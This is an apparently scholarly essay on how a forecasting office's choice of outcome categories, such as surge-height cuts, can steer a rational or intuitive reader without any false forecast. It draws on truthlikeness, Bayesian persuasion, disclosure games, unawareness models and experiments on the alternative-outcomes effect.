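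Miller made a similar argument about yes-or-no properties, which are closer to the events a forecaster names. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One theory says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. But weather can also be described as "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy, or neither. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so the first theory gets all three properties wrong and the second gets only "hot" wrong.

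Simplicity of definition is no basis for choosing between vocabularies when each is simple in its own terms. "Minnesotan" seems contrived and has a complicated definition in ordinary words, but someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither", which is exactly as complicated. Simplicity helps even less with water levels, where "over 2 m" and "over 3 m" are equally simple. A preference for round numbers would put the cuts in different places in metres and in feet.

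A second reply is that some properties mark real divisions in nature and others don't. We might learn from physics that heat and rain do and that Minnesotan weather doesn't. The encyclopedia mentions the objection that we would then need to know which properties are natural before we could estimate how close a theory is to the truth. It suggests in reply that the role natural properties play in causal relations might help us identify them.

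Peter Gärdenfors offers a more definite criterion, which the encyclopedia also discusses. He holds that genuine properties correspond to convex regions, which contain everything between any two of their points. For the original storm's four bands, the criterion rules out "under 1 m or over 3 m" because that event omits the heights in between. Nine of the fourteen possible events meet the criterion, including all six of the office's announcements, from "stays under 3 m" to "exceeds 3 m". The criterion therefore excludes strange events but doesn't choose among the ordinary ones, which an office is much more likely to use.

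In *Corroboration and uncertainty*, Eyre (2024) applies the measurement-error reply to this second argument too. Eyre also suggests treating a theory that makes no prediction about some quantity as if it had made one with enormous uncertainty. That may be fair to a scientific theory, but it would wrongly treat omissions as ignorance when a forecaster selects its events, since the office may know the chance of a surge over 3 m and leave it out.

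The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that contrived properties cause trouble for learning from the past. His example was "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not. Before that date, every green emerald examined is also grue, but the two words imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

The same trick works on a baseline distribution. Call a surge "overish" if it arrives before 2030 and exceeds 2 m, or arrives in 2030 or later and does not exceed 2 m. In the storm office's records, 6% of past surges exceeded 2 m, and the same 6% were overish. For a storm in 2031, projecting the first frequency gives a 6% chance of exceeding 2 m, while projecting the second gives a 94% chance. The records fit both projections equally well, so they can't rule out the second.

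Goodman's own answer was to prefer "entrenched" words, the ones people have long used to generalise from experience. This rules out "overish", and a forecaster who used it would surely have to explain why. But it doesn't help choose between "over 2 m" and "over 3 m", which people have used in much the same way for as long as they have measured floods.

Sometimes a boundary between categories occurs naturally. Water freezes at a particular temperature, so it makes sense to use that temperature as a boundary when forecasting ice. A storm surge has no comparable threshold at 2 m unless somebody has built a sea wall of that height. That threshold then matters to anyone whose house is behind the wall, but other heights matter to someone with a boat on the other side.

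### Savage's small worlds and Levi's question

Even if forecasters use the most detailed list of categories so that nothing is hidden, somebody still has to decide where the detail stops, as with the baseline. Savage (1972) faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, which gave modern Bayesian decision theory its axioms. Savage's ideal decision-maker considers everything that could happen and makes one choice that provides for all of it. Since nobody can do this, people confine their attention to a "small world", a simplified problem with only a few distinctions. Savage admitted being "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and thought the selection might be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside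 a small world, though many later Bayesians apply it everywhere.

Savage thought that people largely agree in practice about how to simplify a problem. That agreement is somewhat reassuring when people simplify their own problems, since they bear the consequences of doing it badly, but less so when a forecaster with its own aims does it for them.

One of Savage's examples suggests a way to detect categories that are too coarse. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the suit, but would change their mind if they learned that the picnic won't be near water. Savage says the consequences they care about are experiences like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a racket and nobody to play, rather than owning a suit. By the same reasoning, "over 1 m" is too coarse for a resident who would stay home for 1.2 m of water and leave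 for 3 m. The test depends on what the resident would do, so its result can vary between residents.

The pragmatist philosopher Isaac Levi made the dependence on a person's purposes explicit in 1967. On Levi's account, as Olsson (2006) explains it in *Potential Answers*, an inquiry begins with a question that determines an "ultimate partition", a set of answers exactly one of which is true given what the inquirer already accepts. The inquirer may then accept one of these answers, or a vaguer statement that covers several, and should weigh the probability of being right against how informative the statement is.

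In Olsson's example, a liquid might turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Each statement's value is its probability minus a penalty for vagueness. The penalty is the share of cells the statement covers, multiplied by the inquirer's boldness. With boldness at 0.3, "red" is worth $0.9 - 0.3\times\tfrac13 = 0.80$ and "red or white" is worth $0.99 - 0.3\times\tfrac23 = 0.79$, so the inquirer should conclude that the liquid will turn red.

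If the inquirer now distinguishes light red from dark red and still gives each cell an equal share, "red" covers two of the four cells and its value falls to 0.75. "Red or white" covers three and has a value of 0.765, so it is now the best conclusion. The inquirer's beliefs about red, white and blue are the same as before, but the extra distinction has changed what the inquirer should conclude. Levi's theory can accommodate this, because someone who cares about shades of red is asking a different question. This means, however, that the partition is correct only relative to the question.

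Olsson also disputes Levi's view that "red or white" counts as a potential answer, since someone who asked for the colour would still want to know it. A forecast of "over 1 m" may likewise leave a resident wanting a more exact figure. If the office writes its own question, however, its answer is complete by its own standard, so Levi's account helps only if the reader chooses the question.

### Letting the reader's decision choose

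The remaining reply is that the correct categories are the ones that matter to the reader's decision. This works better than the other replies for a single reader. In the storm that offices A and B both forecast, the true chance that the water rises more than 2 m above its normal level is 30%, and the true chance that it rises more than 1 m is 60%. A resident whose front door is at 2 m will leave if the chance of more than 2 m exceeds 25%. This resident would correctly leave on B's forecast of 26% but wrongly stay on A's 20%. A neighbour whose door is at 1 m will leave if the chance of more than 1 m exceeds 55%, and so would correctly leave on A's forecast of 60% but wrongly stay on B's 52%.

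The reversal between the two offices makes sense because each office is more useful to a different household. A reader also has reason to ignore differences that would not change their decision, and decision theorists have a formal test for whether a set of categories is enough for a given choice.

But the decision has to be definite, and the office has to know what it is. A public forecast also has many readers. The two households together need cuts at 1 m and 2 m, and a town with doors at every height would need nearly the whole distribution. Some people haven't yet worked out their options, and may think of moving the car uphill only after hearing a forecast. The office can't base the categories on their decision, because that decision partly depends on which categories they hear about.

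An organiser can call a set of categories slanted relative to a particular reader's purposes, but has no set that is neutral for everyone. An announcement about whether water will reach 3 m leaves out what a resident with a door at 2 m needs, but it may be ideal for the operator of a 3 m sea wall. One can still ask whether a forecaster steers its readers, because steering requires only two truthful forecasts that would lead the same reader to different beliefs or actions, and neither has to be neutral.

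## What a rational reader can recover from a selective forecast

Whether an office can steer a reader with truthful forecasts depends on what the reader is choosing between. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ if outcome $s$ occurs. Suppose every action has the same value for all the outcomes within a cell, so that one can write $u(a,c)$ for its value anywhere in cell $c$. The expected value of the action is then

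$$\sum_c P_c\,u(a,c),$$

where $P_c$ is the published probability of the cell. The reader needs no other probabilities. Any truthful list that meets this condition gives every action the same expected value as the full distribution would, so two such lists can't lead the reader to different choices. Categories that meet the condition are decision-sufficient.

*Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) gives an insurance example in which the condition fails. A contract that pays 80% of the cost of surgery has no single value for the category "surgery", because the payment depends on the operation. For the category "surgery that costs $5,000", it always pays $4,000. A buyer could therefore judge the contract from a list of costs without knowing anything about the operations.

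The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since a choice depends only on the differences between actions. If a 4 m surge would wreck the quay and a 2.5 m surge wouldn't, but closing the port makes no difference to the quay, then whoever decides whether to close the port can ignore the quay.

### The harbour master

Suppose closing the port costs £1 million whatever the surge height. Leaving it open costs £5 million in damaged ships if the surge exceeds 2 m, and nothing otherwise. The harbour master should close the port once the chance of a surge above 2 m reaches 20%. Any list of outcome categories with a boundary at 2 m is decision-sufficient for this choice, however coarse it is elsewhere.

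If the list has no boundary at 2 m, the harbour master has to divide up one of the office's cells. A natural way to do so is Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The reader adopts the new probability of each cell and keeps the old proportions within it:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_c P_{\text{new}}(c)\,P_{\text{old}}(A \mid c).$$

In the past, 20% of storms exceeded 1 m and 6% exceeded 2 m, so 30% of the storms that exceeded 1 m also exceeded 2 m. If the office gives a 50% chance of more than 1 m, the harbour master estimates the chance of more than 2 m as $0.50 \times 0.30$, or 15%. If the office instead gives a 10% chance of more than 3 m, a level that 2% of past storms exceeded, the estimate for more than 2 m is $0.10 + 0.90 \times \tfrac{4}{98}$, or about 13.7%.

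| What the office publishes | Possible chance of more than 2 m | Harbour master's estimate | Port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut at 2 m | 26% | 26% | Closes |
| Cuts at 1 m and 3 m | 10% to 50% | 18.9% | Stays open |
| One cut at 1 m | 0% to 50% | 15% | Stays open |
| One cut at 3 m | 10% to 100% | 13.7% | Stays open |
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | 6% | Stays open |

Every forecast in the table is truthful, and the harbour master follows the laws of probability. Yet the port stays open in four cases out of five, at an expected cost of £1.3 million, when closing it would cost £1 million. More detail isn't enough to prevent this. The list with cuts at 1 m and 3 m has three cells and still leads to the wrong decision, although a single cut in the right place would be enough to correct it.

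A forecaster can also steer the harbour master into closing the port needlessly. If another storm had an 80% chance of exceeding 1 m but only a 10% chance of exceeding 2 m, a cut at 1 m would lead the harbour master to estimate a 24% chance of exceeding 2 m and close the port.

This can happen even if the office has no interest in ships. By the chain rule for the log gain, the gain an office loses by publishing a coarser list equals the log error in the harbour master's beliefs after Jeffrey conditioning. That error is 0.054 with a cut at 1 m and 0.073 with a cut at 2 m, so the 1 m cut gives the harbour master a more accurate picture of the storm as a whole, even though it leads to the wrong decision about the port. An office that could publish only one cut, and was rewarded for its log gain over past storms, would choose the 1 m cut because its log gain is higher.

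Jeffrey conditioning is a sensible rule if the forecasting office would have divided the outcomes into the same categories whatever it believed about the storm. If the office chooses the categories after studying the storm, its choice is itself evidence, and a reader who keeps their old relative probabilities within each category ignores that evidence.

### How silence gives the office away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows how much a suspicious reader can recover from selective evidence. In his example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the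 buyer should conclude that it is empty. The same reasoning applies if the seller says only that the quality is at the third, sixth or seventh level. The buyer can rule out the seventh, because a seller at that level would have said so, and then the sixth for the same reason, which leaves the third. Since buyers assume the lowest quality that a statement allows, the seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well disclose the exact number.

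In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman whose reports can be very vague but never false. The salesman could always reveal everything, so in equilibrium (where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour) no report leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The salesman's reports must therefore convey everything that matters to the buyer.

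This argument, known as unravelling, also applies to the storm office. Suppose that among storms with a 50% chance of exceeding 1 m, the office's estimate of the chance of exceeding 2 m is equally often 4%, 12%, 18% or 26%. These average 15%, which matches the past proportions. Suppose also that the harbour master turns ships away in proportion to the chance of exceeding 2 m, and knows that the office wants the ships to stay.

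1. If the office never publishes its figure for 2 m, the harbour master assumes 15%. An office whose figure is 4% or 12% would keep more ships by publishing it.
2. Once the office publishes those figures, silence means 18% or 26%, so the harbour master assumes 22%. An office whose figure is 18% now gains by publishing too.
3. Silence can then only mean 26%, and withholding that figure achieves nothing.

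The harbour master learns the figure in every case, even though nobody required the office to publish it. This result depends on the office not lying. Grossman's buyers can count the apples and hold the seller to a warranty, but the harbour master can't tell from a single storm whether 26% was an honest forecast. A strictly proper score partly replaces the warranty by giving the office a reason to be honest about any figure it publishes, provided the office cares more about its score than about the ships.

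### What the sceptic has to know

The harbour master has to know what the office wants. An office that fears blame for an accident might prefer the port closed, and would then publish 26% but withhold the lower figures. If the harbour master thinks the two motives are equally likely, all four figures are equally likely when the office is silent, and the estimate returns to 15%. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reach a similar conclusion about several informants who compete to influence one decision. A strategically sophisticated reader who understands the relevant variables and the informants' preferences may not need the competition, which generally isn't enough to help a reader who lacks that sophistication or knowledge.

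The harbour master also has to know that the office could have said more. Milgrom notes that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that unravelling can fail when readers are unsure what the sender is able to disclose. It adds that a cost of disclosure can have the same effect.

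A little doubt is enough in the harbour example. Return to the original decision, where the port closes at 20%, and suppose the office publishes its figure for 2 m whenever it has one below that threshold. If there is a one-in-four chance that the office hasn't worked out the figure, silence implies an average chance of

$$\frac{0.25 \times 15\% + 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 26\%}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 19.7\%.$$

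The port stays open. The harbour master has correctly allowed for the office's motive, but cannot tell an office that is withholding a figure of 26% from one that has no figure.

Forecasters often leave things out for the innocent reason that readers won't read a long list. Milgrom analyses a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled on average but doesn't learn everything. This version assumes that the facts are independent of each other given the product's quality, and comparable in how they bear on it. The chances of exceeding 1 m, 2 m and 3 m are neither independent nor equally relevant to a port, so a harbour master couldn't simply copy the buyer's rule.

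Experience could substitute for some of this knowledge. If the office stays silent only when its figure is 26%, about 26% of those storms will exceed 2 m, and a harbour master who keeps records will eventually notice that 15% is too low. But telling 26% from 15% with any confidence takes around fifty such storms. That many would take a long time to reach one harbour, and the office could change its habits in the meantime.

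Finally, the harbour master must be aware that the finer categories exist. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of health inspectors who grade restaurants from A to F. A diner who knows about the grades will suspect a bad one if none is posted in the window, but a diner who has never heard of them can't draw any conclusion. When diners don't know the scale, even a restaurant with an above-average B may do better to hide it, if the owner expects them to think that A means pass and B means fail.

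### When the reader has only two choices

Even a reader who knows all of this may not learn the office's figure. In the unravelling example, an office with a figure of 4% gained by publishing it because the harbour master would turn away fewer ships. That incentive may disappear if the harbour master can only open or close the port. Suppose the office never mentions 2 m, and the harbour master, knowing this, estimates 15% and leaves the port open. Publishing 4% would also leave it open, so the office has no reason to publish, and the unravelling never starts. An office with a figure of 26% benefits because the others stay silent too.

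Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study readers with a limited number of actions. They show that any equilibrium must meet two conditions. The sender must do at least as well as it would by revealing everything, whatever it knows, and each action must be the reader's best choice given the cases in which the reader takes it. If an arrangement meets both conditions and leads to one definite action in each case, some equilibrium produces it. Permanent silence about 2 m meets these requirements, since the port is always open and 15% is below the threshold.

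Full disclosure can also sustain itself. If the harbour master responds to silence by assuming the worst and closing the port, offices with low figures will publish them, which justifies the harbour master's suspicion of those that stay silent. The same harbour and office can therefore settle into either pattern. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) makes a related point about a consumer choosing among a few products. The theory shows that scepticism can protect a reader, but not that a rational reader will always be sceptical.

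In one of Titova and Zhang's examples, the sender's best category has a gap in the middle. A quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reader chooses the low, middle or high action depending on whether its expected value is below 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, or at least 2/3. The sender prefers higher actions. Their best message covers every quality above 21/48 and a thin slice between 8/48 and 11/48. The average over these two stretches is exactly 2/3, just enough for the high action. If the reader knew that the quality lay in the slice, they would take the low action. Gärdenfors's convexity test would reject this category because of the gap, but a sender limited to unbroken ranges might still find a category that benefits them.

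### Choosing the categories before the storm

In these disclosure games, the sender knows the facts before choosing what to say. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who must commit to a way of gathering and reporting information before knowing the facts. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result in full.

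The best design for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven. Exactly half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them. The judge knows that only 30% of all defendants are guilty but sends 60% to prison, and each decision is right given the evidence available in that case.

A prosecutor who already knew the truth couldn't achieve this. Titova and Zhang note that when the defendant was innocent, such a prosecutor would always choose the message that led to conviction, instead of choosing it three times in seven. The judge would expect this, so with only two possible states of the world, the prosecutor would win convictions only against guilty defendants, by proving their guilt.

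The storm office acts like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor if it settles on a format before the storm season. If it always publishes a single cut at 1 m, the harbour master learns nothing from the choice of cut. The correct estimate is then 15% whenever the office says 50%, and the port stays open for all these storms, including those with a 26% chance. Fixing the categories in advance removes the clue that a sceptical reader relies on, and it helps that reader only if the categories are well chosen.

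Titova and Zhang prove that if the reader chooses between two actions and the possible facts form a continuous range, at least one equilibrium gives the sender everything that prior commitment would. In that case, an office that chooses its message separately for each storm can have as much influence as one that commits in advance, by making statements that are vague but verifiably true.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that an expert can get the same payoff as a Bayesian persuader when readers check only calibration. For example, an expert who believes the chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others can announce 60% and 40% instead. These forecasts pass the check because it rains on about 60% of the days with the first forecast and about 40% of the days with the second.

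### Events the reader had not thought of

The harbour master can divide a cell only into outcomes that come to mind. A reader who has never considered a surge over 3 m may overlook it when considering "over 2 m", and may reach a different estimate once somebody mentions it.

Ahn and Ergin model this by giving each event $E$ a weight $\nu(E)$, which shows how much the reader makes of it when it appears on a list. Faced with a list $E_1,\dots,E_n$, the reader assigns the probability

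$$P(E_i) = \frac{\nu(E_i)}{\sum_j \nu(E_j)}.$$

The wording of the list makes no difference if the weight of every event equals the sum of the weights of its parts, but otherwise it can. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3, because there were three cases: heads on the first toss, heads on the second after a tail, and no heads at all. In the model, he gives the three cases equal weight. If he had split the first case into "heads then heads" and "heads then tails" and weighted all four cases equally, he would have got the correct answer, 3/4.

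Now suppose a new harbour master has no records. The office announces a 50% chance of a surge of more than 1 m. For surges above that height, the harbour master gives "1 to 2 m" a weight of 7 and "over 2 m" a weight of 3, which again gives an estimate of 15% for a surge over 2 m. The office then mentions, without attaching any probabilities, that surges over 2 m include those of 2 to 3 m and those of more than 3 m. The harbour master had pictured only surges of 2 to 3 m. If those keep the weight of 3 and the higher surges get a weight of 2, the estimate becomes $0.50 \times \tfrac{5}{12}$, or 20.8%, and the port closes. (The weights are invented.) The office has changed the decision by pointing out what "over 2 m" already meant.

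Ahn and Ergin suggest that if naming an event works by bringing it to mind, a reader's list of events can only become finer over time. They also assume that someone comparing two insurance plans keeps in mind every contingency that either plan mentions. A rival forecaster could therefore repair an omission by naming the missing event, but neither the rival nor the office could undo the effect of naming one.

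Ahn and Ergin's formula describes how a reader weighs the events on a given list. Other economists ask how beliefs should change when the list grows. A common answer is "reverse Bayesianism", which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, a reader who becomes aware of a new event should keep the relative probabilities of the events they were already considering. For example, someone who had considered only surges under 1 m and surges of 1 to 2 m, with probabilities in the ratio 80 to 14, should keep that ratio after hearing about higher surges.

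This resembles Jeffrey conditioning, but it doesn't determine what probability the new event should get, which is the number that matters most for steering. Probabilities of 80%, 14% and 6% keep the ratio between the first two, and so do 40%, 7% and 53%. A reader with the first set would leave the port open, and a reader with the second would close it.

Halpern and Piermont also doubt that the old ratios should always stay the same, because learning that a possibility exists can itself be informative. A resident who learns that the office keeps a separate category for surges over 3 m might reasonably conclude that the coast is more exposed than they had thought, and so raise the probability of 1 to 2 m relative to that of less. In their model, people can suspect that they are missing something and represent it with a placeholder until they learn what it is. This allows a resident to be generally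 wary, but a resident with only a placeholder for the missing event couldn't ask the office for its probability.

An informed party often prefers not to point out what the other party has overlooked. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is hiring a contractor and hasn't thought of every level of cost the contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, a high-cost contractor will mention them, because otherwise the buyer's offer won't be worth accepting. With three cost levels, lower-cost contractors also want to mention the highest one, since they look better by comparison. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, however, no contractor mentions them, because doing so would make all of them look expensive, and the buyer learns nothing from their silence. Francetich and Schipper report that Heifetz,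 Meier and Schipper showed in 2021 how unravelling breaks down when readers are unaware of a dimension the sender could have disclosed something about.

Unawareness also differs from thinking an event is impossible. Someone who gives a surge over 3 m a probability of zero will bet heavily that the water stays below that height. Schipper, in separate work on choice under unawareness, shows that a person unaware of an event behaves as if neither the event nor its opposite mattered. Offering bets could in principle distinguish the two cases, but describing the bet would make the person aware of the event.

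### From models to readers

None of these models can show how a particular reader will respond. The unravelling argument shows what a reader who follows every step would conclude, but Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that people in earlier experiments stayed too optimistic about what a sender had left out. Models of unawareness take the reader's blind spots as given, and Ahn and Ergin acknowledge that it would be hard to tell someone who had never conceived of an event from someone who had merely overlooked it.

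A model that predicted readers' beliefs to within a percentage point could still get their decisions wrong. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, separate a sender's wording, which sets the reader's initial beliefs, from its evidence, which the reader uses to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. They take the effect of wording on belief as a given function and use language models to estimate it. They prove that, with the evidence held fixed, a slight change in the initial belief can make the sender's payoff jump. The harbour master's threshold produces the same kind of jump, since moving an estimate from 19.9% to 20% closes the port.

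A reader's mistake can also hurt the sender. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2024) gives an example in which a consultant who cares about sustainability advises a company that cares about profit. If the company wrongly treats sustainability and profit as unrelated, it becomes harder to persuade, and the consultant has to make the advice more informative about profit. The company's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.643, while the consultant's falls from 0.95 to 0.907. With other starting probabilities, the same mistake leaves the company worse off.

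Ahn and Ergin's formula has a similar limit, because it fits both readers who react to wording and readers who don't. If splitting "over 2 m" into two categories made no difference to a harbour master, the weights of the two parts would add up to the weight of the whole, and the formula would fit just as well.

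## Experiments on readers given equal probabilities in different groupings

A rational harbour master needs only a category boundary at 2 m, no matter how the office groups the other heights. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people are as indifferent to grouping. They tell people how likely an outcome is and change only how the alternatives are divided.

### Raffles, cookies and classrooms

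Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked people to imagine a charity raffle in which they held 21 of the 88 tickets. Half of them read that five other guests held between 12 and 15 tickets each. The rest read that one guest held 52 and the other four held between 2 and 6 each. The chance of winning is 23.9% in both versions. People rated their chance on a scale of phrases from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). The average rating was 6.1 when the other guests held similar numbers of tickets and 5.3 when one guest held 52. Both averages were above 5, which meant "as likely as unlikely".

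A separate group answered in percentages. Their averages were about 33% and 31%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The second study used numbers too small for people to misjudge the total, as they may have done in the raffle, which required some mental addition. In the new scenario, a girl reaches into a jar without looking and takes out one of its two chocolate-chip cookies. People rated this outcome 4.2 on the verbal scale when the other seven cookies were all of different kinds, and 3.1 when they were all oatmeal. The percentage answers averaged 25% and 24%, respectively. One might have predicted the opposite result on the verbal scale, since the second jar held only one other kind of cookie.

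In both studies, the regrouping also changed whether the outcome was the most likely single result. In the third study, the outcome was the most likely one in both groupings. A student called Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week, and people judged whether he had cleaned a particular one. They were more confident that he had when four others cleaned the remaining 20 rooms (7, 5, 5 and 3) than when one other person cleaned all 20. The averages were 13.9 and 11.9 on a 21-point verbal scale, and 12.3 and 11.7 on a numerical scale of the same length.

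The evidence that grouping leaves readers' numerical responses unchanged is weaker than the evidence that it changes their feelings. The effect was significantly larger on the verbal scale than on the numerical one only in the cookie study. In the other two studies, the numerical responses moved slightly in the same direction as the verbal ones, and the data can't rule out a smaller effect on them.

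### One hurricane, two maps

The fourth study is the closest to the storm office's situation, because it redraws the categories of a forecast. Windschitl and Wells asked 152 people to imagine living in Sunbury, a town on the coast of Georgia, with a hurricane due to strike within 24 hours. They were told that damage would be heavy but mostly confined to where the hurricane hit. Each person saw one of two weather service maps, which divided the coast into sections and gave the chance of a strike on each.

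| | Many sections | Few sections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a strike on Sunbury | 21% | 21% |
| Chances for the other sections | 17%, 17%, 16%, 15%, 5%, 3% | 70%, 3% |
| Average concern (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Average inclination to flee inland (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Both maps printed Sunbury's 21%, so nobody had to calculate anything. The second map only combined five sections into one, which readers of the first could have done themselves. Readers were still noticeably more concerned when the map showed the sections separately.

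The maps also differed slightly in that 5% of the probability extended into North Carolina on the map with many sections, while none did on the other. Windschitl and Wells did this deliberately, so that the danger lay farther from Sunbury on average on the map they expected to cause more concern. This difference should have worked against their result. A remaining problem is that the map with many sections also shows where the 70% lies. Someone who feared a near miss could see how much of the danger was just up the coast, and so had a legitimate reason to respond differently, although the scenario played down damage from near misses.

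Willingness to flee was the same on both maps, which Windschitl and Wells had not expected. They suggest that the feeling of certainty may influence concern more than it influences a decision to move. The scenario may also have made the decision too easy. Readers were offered a relative's house an hour away, and many people would accept that offer if the chance of a hurricane were one in five. The average of 7.3 suggests that most were already inclined to go. A change in concern can change the decision only of someone who is nearly undecided, so a study with a more difficult evacuation might have found a difference.

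### Comparing an outcome with its strongest rival

Windschitl and Wells think people judge uncertainty in two ways. When people reason deliberately, they compare an outcome with all its alternatives combined, as probability theory requires, but when they judge intuitively, they compare it with one alternative at a time and give most weight to the most likely one. Sunbury's 21% is higher than any other section's on the first map, but looks small beside the 70% on the second. Asking for a percentage encourages deliberate reasoning, which would explain why the effect is harder to find in numerical answers.

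In a test of part of this explanation, 157 people imagined a raffle in which they knew how the players ranked by tickets held, but not how many tickets the others had. They were asked which rival's number they would choose to learn. Of the 137 with a preference, 118 chose the rival with the most tickets. This held whether they themselves were first, third or last.

Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, measured the effect more systematically. They showed 96 students a series of raffles and asked them to rate how they felt "at a gut level" about their chances, from 1 ("not good at all") to 9 ("very good"). In one set of raffles, the student always held 17 of the 59 tickets.

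| Tickets held by the five rivals | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| 9, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 6.67 |
| 16, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 5.79 |
| 32, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4.67 |

Across all five sets, the average rating fell from 6.72 for the most even distribution to 5.29 for the most lopsided. Removing enough of the rivals' tickets to raise the true chance from 32% to 41% raised the rating by only 0.31. 84% of the students rated the even raffles higher than the lopsided ones, so a few confused students don't explain the difference. But the instructions asked for initial impressions and told students not to analyse the odds carefully, whereas a resident deciding whether to leave home would presumably think harder.

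Another experiment added tickets to different rivals. Giving them to the strongest rival lowered the average rating by 1.07, while giving the same number to the second strongest lowered it by 0.41. If $F$ is the student's own tickets and $A$ is the strongest rival's, a simple model says that the feeling of certainty depends on

$$\frac{F}{F+A}.$$

In the first experiment, this ratio accounted for 82% of the variation in average ratings between raffles, and the true probability accounted for 39%.

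The storm office could make "over 2 m" feel more or less likely, without changing its 26%, by changing how it groups the lower heights. If it lists only "under 2 m" as the alternative, the same ratio is $26/(26+74)$, or 0.26. If it splits the safe heights at 1 m, the most likely alternative has a 50% probability and the ratio rises to 0.34. If it then splits "under 1 m" into two bands of 25% each, the ratio rises to 0.51. All three lists have a boundary at 2 m, so a rational harbour master would respond to each in the same way, but a worried resident might not.

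The model works less well for unlikely outcomes. In an experiment where most rivals held more tickets than the student, the even raffles averaged 3.54 and the lopsided ones 3.26. The true probability accounted for 91% of the variation and the ratio for 60%. Windschitl and Young suggest that people in a weak position may think more carefully about their chances, or pay more attention to the weaker rivals. Regrouping the alternatives may therefore do less to change how people feel about unlikely events, which are the subject of many of the most important warnings.

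Research on confidence in visual judgments gives the idea some support. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, had people sort images into three categories. Their confidence depended more on the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers than on the probability of the best answer alone. Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev (2025), in *Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task*, found that people were more confident when they had more options, even when their accuracy was the same. This may be because the remaining probability was spread over more options, making each one less likely. In both studies, however, people judged their own answers rather than a published forecast.

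These results seem to contradict the example in which naming the parts of "over 2 m" made the harbour master think it more likely. By that logic, splitting the alternatives should make them seem more likely and Sunbury's 21% less likely. Partition dependence, the tendency of people who assign probabilities themselves to drift towards equal shares for each listed category, would have the same effect. Windschitl and Young suggest that naming the parts of an event raises its judged probability by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. A map or raffle that lists every outcome with its number leaves none to overlook, so how likely an outcome feels depends on how it compares with its strongest rival. Windschitl and Young had not tested this explanation directly.

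### Adding outcomes that hardly anyone expects

An office paid by a score that uses equal shares as its baseline could gain by adding bands it considered impossible, and these extra bands may also affect readers. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students how likely it was that pizza had come first in a survey of American children's favourite dinners. Some students saw only pizza and hamburger listed, while others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Those who saw all four dishes rated pizza as more likely to have won. Over ten such questions, adding two implausible options raised the average rating from 8.55 to 9.37 on an 11-point scale.

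This can't be correct, because another possible winner can only lower pizza's chance of winning. The mistake is easier to see in a raffle where students held 45 tickets against a single rival's 53 and rated their chances 4.65 out of 9. When three more players joined with 3, 4 and 3 tickets, the rating rose to 5.79, although the chance of winning had fallen from 46% to 42%.

Windschitl and Chambers consider two explanations. Easy comparisons may make an outcome look stronger, or people may average the strength of its rivals, in which case weak ones bring the average down. If people were only averaging, moderately weak players should also have made students more optimistic, but they did not. Another result also fits the first explanation better. People thought the favourites in the surveys were stronger when they had just read about the implausible options, even though the questions asked for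 a comparison with everything of that type, such as how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods.

Adding absurdly high surge bands would be a clumsy way for the office to raise alarm. When the students rated every option, the implausible options raised the ratings of all the plausible ones, including hamburger, so the extra bands might make both "over 2 m" and "under 2 m" feel more likely.

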